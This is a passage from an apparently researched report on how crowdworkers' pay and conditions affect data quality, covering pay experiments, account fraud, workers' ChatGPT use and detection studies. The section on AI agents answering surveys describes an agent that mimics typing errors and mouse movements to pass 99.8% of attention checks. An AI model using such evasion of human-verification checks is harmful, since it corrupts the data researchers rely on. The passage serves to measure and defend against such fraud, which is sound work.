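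The higher pay raised the average fairness rating from 2.92 to 3.59, and workers were more satisfied. It had no direct effect on either task. The better-paid group clicked slightly less, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Workers who felt more fairly paid did click more, by about 5.6 clicks for each additional point on the fairness scale. Ye and colleagues concluded that higher pay improved performance indirectly, by making workers feel more fairly paid. They estimated this indirect effect at about four clicks, compared with an average of 147. They found no such effect on reading the instructions.

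This is weak evidence that fair pay improves data. The researchers assigned pay at random but could not do the same for the feeling of fairness, which they asked about after the tasks. People who had clicked a lot may have been more willing to agree that their pay was "justified given my performance". Click counts also measure speed more than accuracy.

Workers often link pay to data quality. In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, a 2022 survey, one worker said that people "will probably rush through" an underpaid task but want to give good data to a generous requester. Litman's finding that workers spent less time on low-paid tasks is consistent with this, although faster answers are not always worse.

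### Larger differences in pay

Three other experiments tested wider gaps in pay or longer tasks. Andersen and Lau (2018), in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, had people follow a simulated election campaign that could take an hour. Robertson and Yoon (2019), in *You Get What You Pay For*, gave workers ten questions in mathematics and logic. Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021), in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, paid people to take a half-hour set of personality and reasoning tests and invited everyone to repeat it about six weeks later.

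| Experiment | Task | Workers | Pay | Effect of higher pay on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | $0.50 or $1.50 | 1.3 more of 20 found |
| Ho and colleagues | Comparing images | 800 invited | $0.50 or $1.50 | More correct answers |
| Ye and colleagues | Clicking a button, following an instruction | 152 | $0.40 or $1 | No direct effect |
| Andersen and Lau | Following an election campaign | 364 | $2, $4, $6 or $8 | No consistent effect |
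| Robertson and Yoon | Mathematics and logic questions | 1,000 | $0.50 or $1.50, or slightly less plus bonuses | Better, but it varied by question |
| Auer and colleagues | Personality and reasoning tests | 359 | $0.50, $1 or $2 at first | No convincing effect |

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Andersen and Lau had no right answers to compare, so they measured whether people paid attention and how they used the information. In the $2 group, 85.7% passed one of the attention checks, compared with 100% in the other groups, but this gap did not persist. Auer and colleagues also relied partly on attention checks, and the average worker passed about 4.5 out of 5. Such checks can identify workers who are not reading, but they cannot show whether those who are reading could have tried harder.

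Robertson and Yoon asked harder questions, including one that only about 10% of people got right. They found that both the amount and the structure of pay had substantial effects. The group with the highest pay and a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer spent about nine minutes on the questions, while the others averaged less than seven. But each group did the task on a different day, so differences in who was on the site may explain some of the gap.

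Pay had a much clearer effect on whether people came back. In a study by Auer and colleagues, 7 of the 40 people who were paid 50 cents and offered the same again returned for the second round, compared with 28 of the 40 who were paid $2 and then offered $8. This matters for annotation projects that last for months, because each person who leaves takes their knowledge of the guidelines with them. Low pay could therefore cost a client money even if it didn't make individual answers worse.

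### What this means for annotation

These experiments suggest that higher pay is most likely to help when a worker can improve the answer by trying harder. Pay might therefore matter more for drawing a tight outline around a cyclist, which takes patience, than for recognising a stop sign. A rater comparing two chatbot answers will probably judge them better by checking the facts in both than by skimming them, but extra effort may add little when the question is which poem is nicer. The point about chatbot ratings is a prediction, because none of the experiments described here tested them.

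Ho and colleagues recommend checking whether a bonus is likely to help by running a small, cheap trial at a fixed price and comparing the time people take with the quality of their work. If slower workers do better, a bonus may be worth trying. The requester should also compare the bonus with other uses of the money. For the $1.50 it cost to get one proofreader to find 1.3 more spelling mistakes, a requester could have hired three proofreaders at 50 cents each and combined their lists.

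Workers also have to believe that somebody will notice good work, which is difficult when there is no correct answer to check against. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared ways of rewarding people in this situation. Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating how others would answer. The two best schemes produced almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08, according to figures quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Purely social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect.

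Paying raters more for matching the majority could backfire with preference ratings, because it gives them a reason to hide honest disagreement. A client needs to see that disagreement to learn what people think of a chatbot's answer.

Finally, pay can change who does the work. Fewer workers take lower-paying surveys, according to Litman, but Andersen and Lau found no significant differences in age, sex, race or politics between people who accepted $2 and people who accepted $8. But a cardiologist is unlikely to check medical answers for $5 an hour, so a client who needs a specialist has to pay enough to recruit one, even if an extra dollar would barely change that person's effort.

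Several of these experiments used only American workers. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* (Medvedev et al., 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which Americans and Indians pressed keys for ten minutes. Money motivated people more than psychological encouragement did, but the difference was larger among the Americans. The task measured only effort, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for accuracy.

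### Gift cards and late payment

The experiments described here varied how much workers were paid and what they had to do to earn it. None compared gift cards with cash, or prompt payment with late payment. The American workers in them could have their earnings sent to a bank account, so the results provide little evidence about people who could be paid only in store credit.

A worker who has to sell credit at a 20% discount presumably responds as if the pay were 20% lower. On most tasks this would hardly affect accuracy, though it might make the worker less likely to return. Late payment could do more harm if workers begin to doubt they will be paid at all, because careful work would then seem no more likely to earn money than careless work.

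### The ethical case for fair pay

Andersen and Lau found almost no practical benefit from paying more, but still treated fair pay as an ethical obligation. They mentioned $6 an hour as a commonly suggested rate. Auer and colleagues argued that workers are especially vulnerable because they have little power to negotiate and low pay does not seem to reduce the quality of their work.

Whether or not higher pay improves data, data quality is a poor basis for deciding what pay is fair. A client interested only in accuracy would refuse to pay 5 cents more for a label if that made it worth only 3 cents more, whether the worker was earning $2 an hour or $20. A worker paid $2 for an hour of useful work has the same grounds for complaint even if $10 would not have made them more careful.

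## How do working conditions affect the reliability of the data?

In the pay experiments, paying more for the same task often did little to improve accuracy, but the amount of pay is only one working condition. Conditions could also cause errors by leading workers to rush, guess what the requester wants, work through somebody else's account, or leave for a better platform.

### Rushing

A piece rate can reward workers for speed even when they make more mistakes. Suppose a worker is paid 5 cents per image and labels 120 images an hour, earning $6. Working twice as fast raises the worker's earnings to $12. If the share of wrong labels also rises from 5% to 15%, the requester gets 36 wrong labels an hour instead of 6, but the worker keeps the extra $6 unless somebody checks the labels. This is consistent with Mason and Watts's finding that a quota produced better work than a piece rate.

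Evidence from real platforms is harder to interpret. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same survey to about 500 people on each of several sites. Reading it in full took at least three minutes, but 17% of Mechanical Turk workers finished in less time, compared with 10% on Prolific. Both groups received a fixed 96 cents. University students who took the survey for course credit rushed as often as the Mechanical Turk workers, so people may rush through any dull task with a fixed reward, even when the reward isn't money.

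Piece rates give annotators an incentive to rush, but there is only moderate evidence that piece rates cause many errors. None of these groups worked for an hourly wage, which would have been the natural comparison.

### Guessing what the requester wants

A worker who fears having their work rejected may give the answer the requester seems to expect. Suppose the instructions say to label faces as happy, sad or angry, and the worker thinks a man in one photograph just looks tired. The safest choice is probably "sad", because complaining about the list of labels gains the worker nothing and might lose them the pay.

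*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) argues that poverty and a lack of other work make annotators dependent on requesters and therefore obedient to their instructions. The requester decides in advance which labels count as true, and workers learn not to question them. This explains well why a bad instruction might go unreported, but it doesn't show how many labels are wrong as a result. Clients also often need workers to obey. If the guidelines count tricycles as bicycles, a worker who follows them makes the data more consistent.

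In a survey reported in *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors* (2016), Mechanical Turk workers said they answered in a way that would support the researcher's hypothesis 32% of the time on average. The figure was 18% for students and 34% for people recruited from the local community, who had no approval rate to protect. Fear of rejection therefore can't be the main reason people do this, and the evidence that it leads workers to do so is weak.

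### Borrowed and disguised accounts

Limiting tasks and payout to certain countries encourages people elsewhere to use somebody else's account. AlgorithmWatch found a black market for accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific.

Strong evidence suggests that many people on Mechanical Turk disguised their location. The Association for Psychological Science's *These Aren't the Bots You're Looking For* reports that, after a sudden rise in poor answers in 2018, an investigation traced about 60 suspicious locations to server farms, through which people can route their connection to appear to be in another country. In *Changes in substance use, recovery, and quality of life*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic that admitted only US residents, 5% of the data passed every check. Of the participants who passed strict attention and comprehension checks, 19% were probably outside the United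 States.

*Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* cites a report on several studies that recruited people with particular traits, in which between 24% and 83% of respondents had probably falsely claimed a trait to qualify.

Workers who give a false location may still label data accurately, depending on the task. Someone in Nairobi can outline a car as well as someone in Ohio, but may not know whether a phrase sounds rude to an American. Shared accounts make approval rates less reliable. If four people use one account, its approval rate is an average of their work, and a requester who relies on that rate cannot know which of them will do the next task.

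It is less certain that payout rules led workers to pose as Americans. Much of the disguised work seems to have come from India, where Amazon offered payment in rupees for years. Indian workers probably wanted American accounts mainly for the tasks open only to Americans.

### When careful workers leave

If conditions on a platform get worse, the workers with the best alternatives are likely to leave first. Suppose a platform has 800 careful workers and 200 careless ones. If 600 of the careful workers move to a competitor, the careless share rises from 20% to 50%, even though nobody works any differently.

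This fits Krista Pawloski's account in The Next Web of workers moving to rivals, and her own experience after her suspension. But the careless share would also have reached 50% if all 800 careful workers had stayed and 600 careless ones had joined. Telling the two explanations apart would require a study that follows individual workers from one platform to another, and none seems to exist. For now, the evidence for this route is testimony and the drop in quality.

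### AI use in 2023

Workers can also give a task to a chatbot. The best-known estimate of how many do so comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical paper's abstract into about 100 words. Around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, 44 workers submitted 46 usable summaries.

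To detect AI use, the researchers trained a program on summaries they generated with ChatGPT and on summaries that people had written for an earlier study. In tests, the program told the two apart 99% of the time. It then estimated the probability that each of the 46 new summaries was AI-written. That probability was above 50% for 21 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%). The widely quoted range of 33% to 46% comes from these two cut-offs. The margin of error is wider, from 20% to 61%, because the sample is so small.

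The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which supported the result. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the program classified all five summaries as human-written. Thirteen pasted summaries had little text in common with the original abstract, and the program classified 10 of them as AI-written.

Veselovsky and colleagues based their estimate on summarising, which they chose because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. They said it was unclear whether the result would hold for other tasks. For example, a worker drawing boxes around cyclists in June 2023 could not have used ChatGPT to do the job.

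In July 2023 a larger team, including one author from Prolific, repeated the task on that platform. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that about a third of 168 workers appeared to have used AI. The team then divided 720 more workers into nine groups to test ways of preventing it. An estimated 27.6% of workers used AI when there were no restrictions, compared with 15.9% when the researchers asked them directly not to and showed the text as an image, which workers could not copy.

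When workers were asked directly not to use AI, the summaries that looked human kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords. AI-written summaries kept more of these keywords than human ones did. A client who only wanted good summaries might have been happy with the AI-written ones, but could have bought them from an AI company for much less than $1 each.

### AI use since then

Estimates from the next three years range from 1% to 84%:

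| Study | Platform and date | Work | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summarising | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summarising | About a third of workers |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | Five-minute survey | 84% of workers |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Five-minute survey | 8% of workers |
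| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022–February 2026 | Studies of all kinds | 1% of submissions |

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid participants $1.25 to take a survey about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use if a participant copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. The 84% rate of suspected AI use could be too high, because some people who "admitted" it may have been clicking at random. But other evidence also suggested AI use. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users across both platforms named a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

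The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference could be due to chance. They also did worse on a simple comprehension question that chatbots answer correctly, which suggests that they used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, AI use seemed to fall, but 29% of that group gave useless answers such as "yes" to questions that called for a sentence.

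The most direct evidence on workers' use of AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which had no funding from a platform. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, only 1% of the submissions involved it, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those. The true share may be higher, because the histories leave out other chatbots, which most of the workers also used. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, and other workers may use AI less.

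These results offer little support for the idea that pressure to earn drives AI use. Workers who completed more studies in a day were no more likely to use AI, and AI use was more common on better-paid studies, even after the researchers controlled for study length. This doesn't show that higher pay causes AI use, since better-paid studies may be harder. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial with a planned sample of about 4,000 people, is designed to test this by varying base pay.

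Clients approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for the others. They also approved all 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a recorded decision and were for tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI. The threat of rejection did very little to stop this kind of cheating, though workers may worry a great deal about being rejected unfairly.

### AI agents that answer surveys

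An AI agent can now complete a whole survey on its own. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built one that simulated typing errors and mouse movements and passed 99.8% of attention checks, according to Moss's post *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud* on CloudResearch's website.

Few respondents seem to have been using AI agents by early 2026. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its detector flagged 11–16% of those on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. Even the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas real AI agents did better than people on nearly every measure.

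Prolific funded this study, built the detector and employs two of the authors. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector caught all 125 AI-completed surveys in a trial and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check this result because Prolific has not let them use the tool.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found more failures. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed tests meant to catch AI, depending on the platform. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives the rates as 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch (presumably its own platform, Connect) and 40% on Mechanical Turk. But 2.4% of people the researchers had verified in person also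 failed, and careless people might fail more often. Both studies found that Mechanical Turk was much worse than Prolific, but they differed on how many agents there were.

### Errors that a majority vote cannot remove

Clients often protect themselves against bad answers by giving each item to several workers and taking the majority answer. Suppose 1,000 photographs each need a yes-or-no label, and every worker is right 80% of the time. One worker would get 200 wrong. With three workers who make their mistakes independently, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

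chance that the majority is right = 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

That leaves 104 wrong labels instead of 200. Now suppose that some of the workers copy their answers from the same AI model, which is also right 80% of the time:

| Who labels each photograph | Wrong labels out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One worker | 200 |
| Three independent workers | 104 |
| Five independent workers | 58 |
| Five workers, two of whom copy the same AI | 104 |
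| Five workers, three of whom copy the same AI | 200 |

If at least three of the five workers copy the AI's answer, the majority label will always match the AI's, so the client pays for five answers that are no more accurate than the AI's alone. If all five copy it, they will also agree on the 200 wrong labels, and the client may take this agreement as a sign that those labels are right.

Workers' answers can also share mistakes because one person runs three of the five accounts, or because all five workers misread an unclear instruction in the same way. There is some evidence that AI use makes answers more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues scored the AI-written summaries at 45.6% on a measure of similarity and the human ones at 27.1%, and Xu and Malkin also found that suspected AI answers resembled one another more. People who put the same question to the same model are likely to submit answers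 with similar wording and similar mistakes, though the two are not the same.

Copying does not always make the labels less accurate. If three of the five workers copied a model that was right 95% of the time, 50 labels would be wrong, slightly fewer than if all five worked independently. But copying would still defeat the purpose of some projects. A company that wants to know which of two chatbot answers people prefer would get a chatbot's choices instead. And if the company used the labels to test the model the workers had copied, the model's mistakes would be counted as correct and it would get a perfect score.

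### Comparing the platforms

Mechanical Turk came out worst in each of these comparisons with other platforms:

| Study | Measure | Mechanical Turk | Others | Ties to a platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and colleagues | High-quality respondents | 26% | Prolific 68%, screened Mechanical Turk workers 62% | No platform funding |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected AI use | 84% | Prolific 8% | University researchers |
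| Gordon and colleagues | Flagged as bots or agents | 11–16% | 1% or less | Funded by Prolific |

Independent funding matters here because the platforms compete for researchers' business. Before Douglas and colleagues' study, a team linked to Prolific had published a comparison in which Prolific did best. CloudResearch complained that the team had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters, and the team then added a second study with the filters on.

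Douglas and colleagues counted respondents as high-quality only if they passed at least four of five attention checks, spent at least three minutes on the survey, and had a unique internet address and location. Respondents who wrote nonsense in the comment box or said their own data was poor did not qualify. By this standard, each high-quality respondent cost the researchers $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific, although workers on both sites received 96 cents.

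The comparison doesn't show that Prolific's better conditions produced better data, because Prolific had a different pool of workers, screened them differently and paid them in cash. Workers were paid the same 96 cents, but their situations weren't necessarily equal, because they might have earned quite different amounts in the rest of the week. To isolate the effect of conditions, a platform would have to randomly assign similar workers to, say, different payout methods or rejection rules.

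The 62% in the table better shows what screening alone can do. It comes from workers on Mechanical Turk, not Connect, who had passed CloudResearch's filters and did the same survey for the same 96 cents in Amazon credit. Some of the improvement was automatic, since the filters blocked duplicate addresses and suspicious locations, which also counted against a respondent in the quality score. But 82% of the screened workers correctly identified a short video they had watched earlier, compared with 52% of the unscreened workers and 83% of those on Prolific. Most of the gap disappeared without any change in pay or payout.

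Amazon's own screening shows a similar pattern. In 2024, Shimoni and Axelrod (2025, *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*) paid workers $2 for a questionnaire that included five checks, such as the statement that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. At least 90% of workers with Amazon's Masters status passed all five, compared with fewer than 20% of the others. Requiring an approval rate of 95% made almost no difference. One reason may be that careless workers can keep a good record because academics usually pay everybody who finishes (*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, 2026).

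Even this comparison does not completely separate the effects of workers' own traits from those of their working conditions. In Toxtli and colleagues' study, Masters spent much less of their time unpaid than other workers did, so they may have been under less pressure as well as being more careful.

### Was fraud the real cause?

The main rival explanation is that Mechanical Turk's data got worse because dishonest people joined, not because honest people were badly treated. Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, based on four studies over five years. Several of these researchers have ties to CloudResearch, which sells screening and so benefits if screening can solve the problem.

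The researchers showed pictures of objects to workers who had given poor data in studies whose participants were supposedly American. When an object had different names in American and Indian English, such as "eggplant" and "brinjal", 96% of these workers gave the Indian name. The researchers also held video interviews with people whose answers looked automated, and found that they were real people who often spoke little English. They also found people trading Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook.

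Weak identity checks made fraud easier. Around the start of 2020, Amazon Mechanical Turk said it checked every American worker's identity documents but was still only planning to validate the identity of all international workers. Checking documents when an account opens also doesn't show who is using it a year later. The timing fits the fraud explanation too. CloudResearch's records show that average hourly pay rose between 2015 and 2019, so falling pay is unlikely to explain the surge of bad data in 2018.

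Higher pay could have made the fraud worse. Xu and Malkin's five-minute survey paid $1.25, slightly more than Egyptian platform workers earned in an average hour. Without better identity checks, doubling the pay would also have doubled the reward for taking the survey under a false name.

Fraud is therefore the best-supported explanation for the decline in survey data on Mechanical Turk. Working conditions also mattered, because country limits helped create the market for accounts and some of the poor work did not involve fraud. The psychologist Justin Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that one notorious Mechanical Turk survey had paid too little for a long and boring task, although its organisers blamed bots for nearly all their bad data.

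Nearly all of this research is about surveys, so it is less clear how far it applies to annotation on managed platforms. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says his company uses "bank-grade ID verification" and began checking for AI agents in February 2026, yet people were still selling Prolific accounts. Stricter checks raise the price of a borrowed account, but people abroad still have the same reasons to want one. If a platform opened more of its work to them under their own names, it would also know who was answering.
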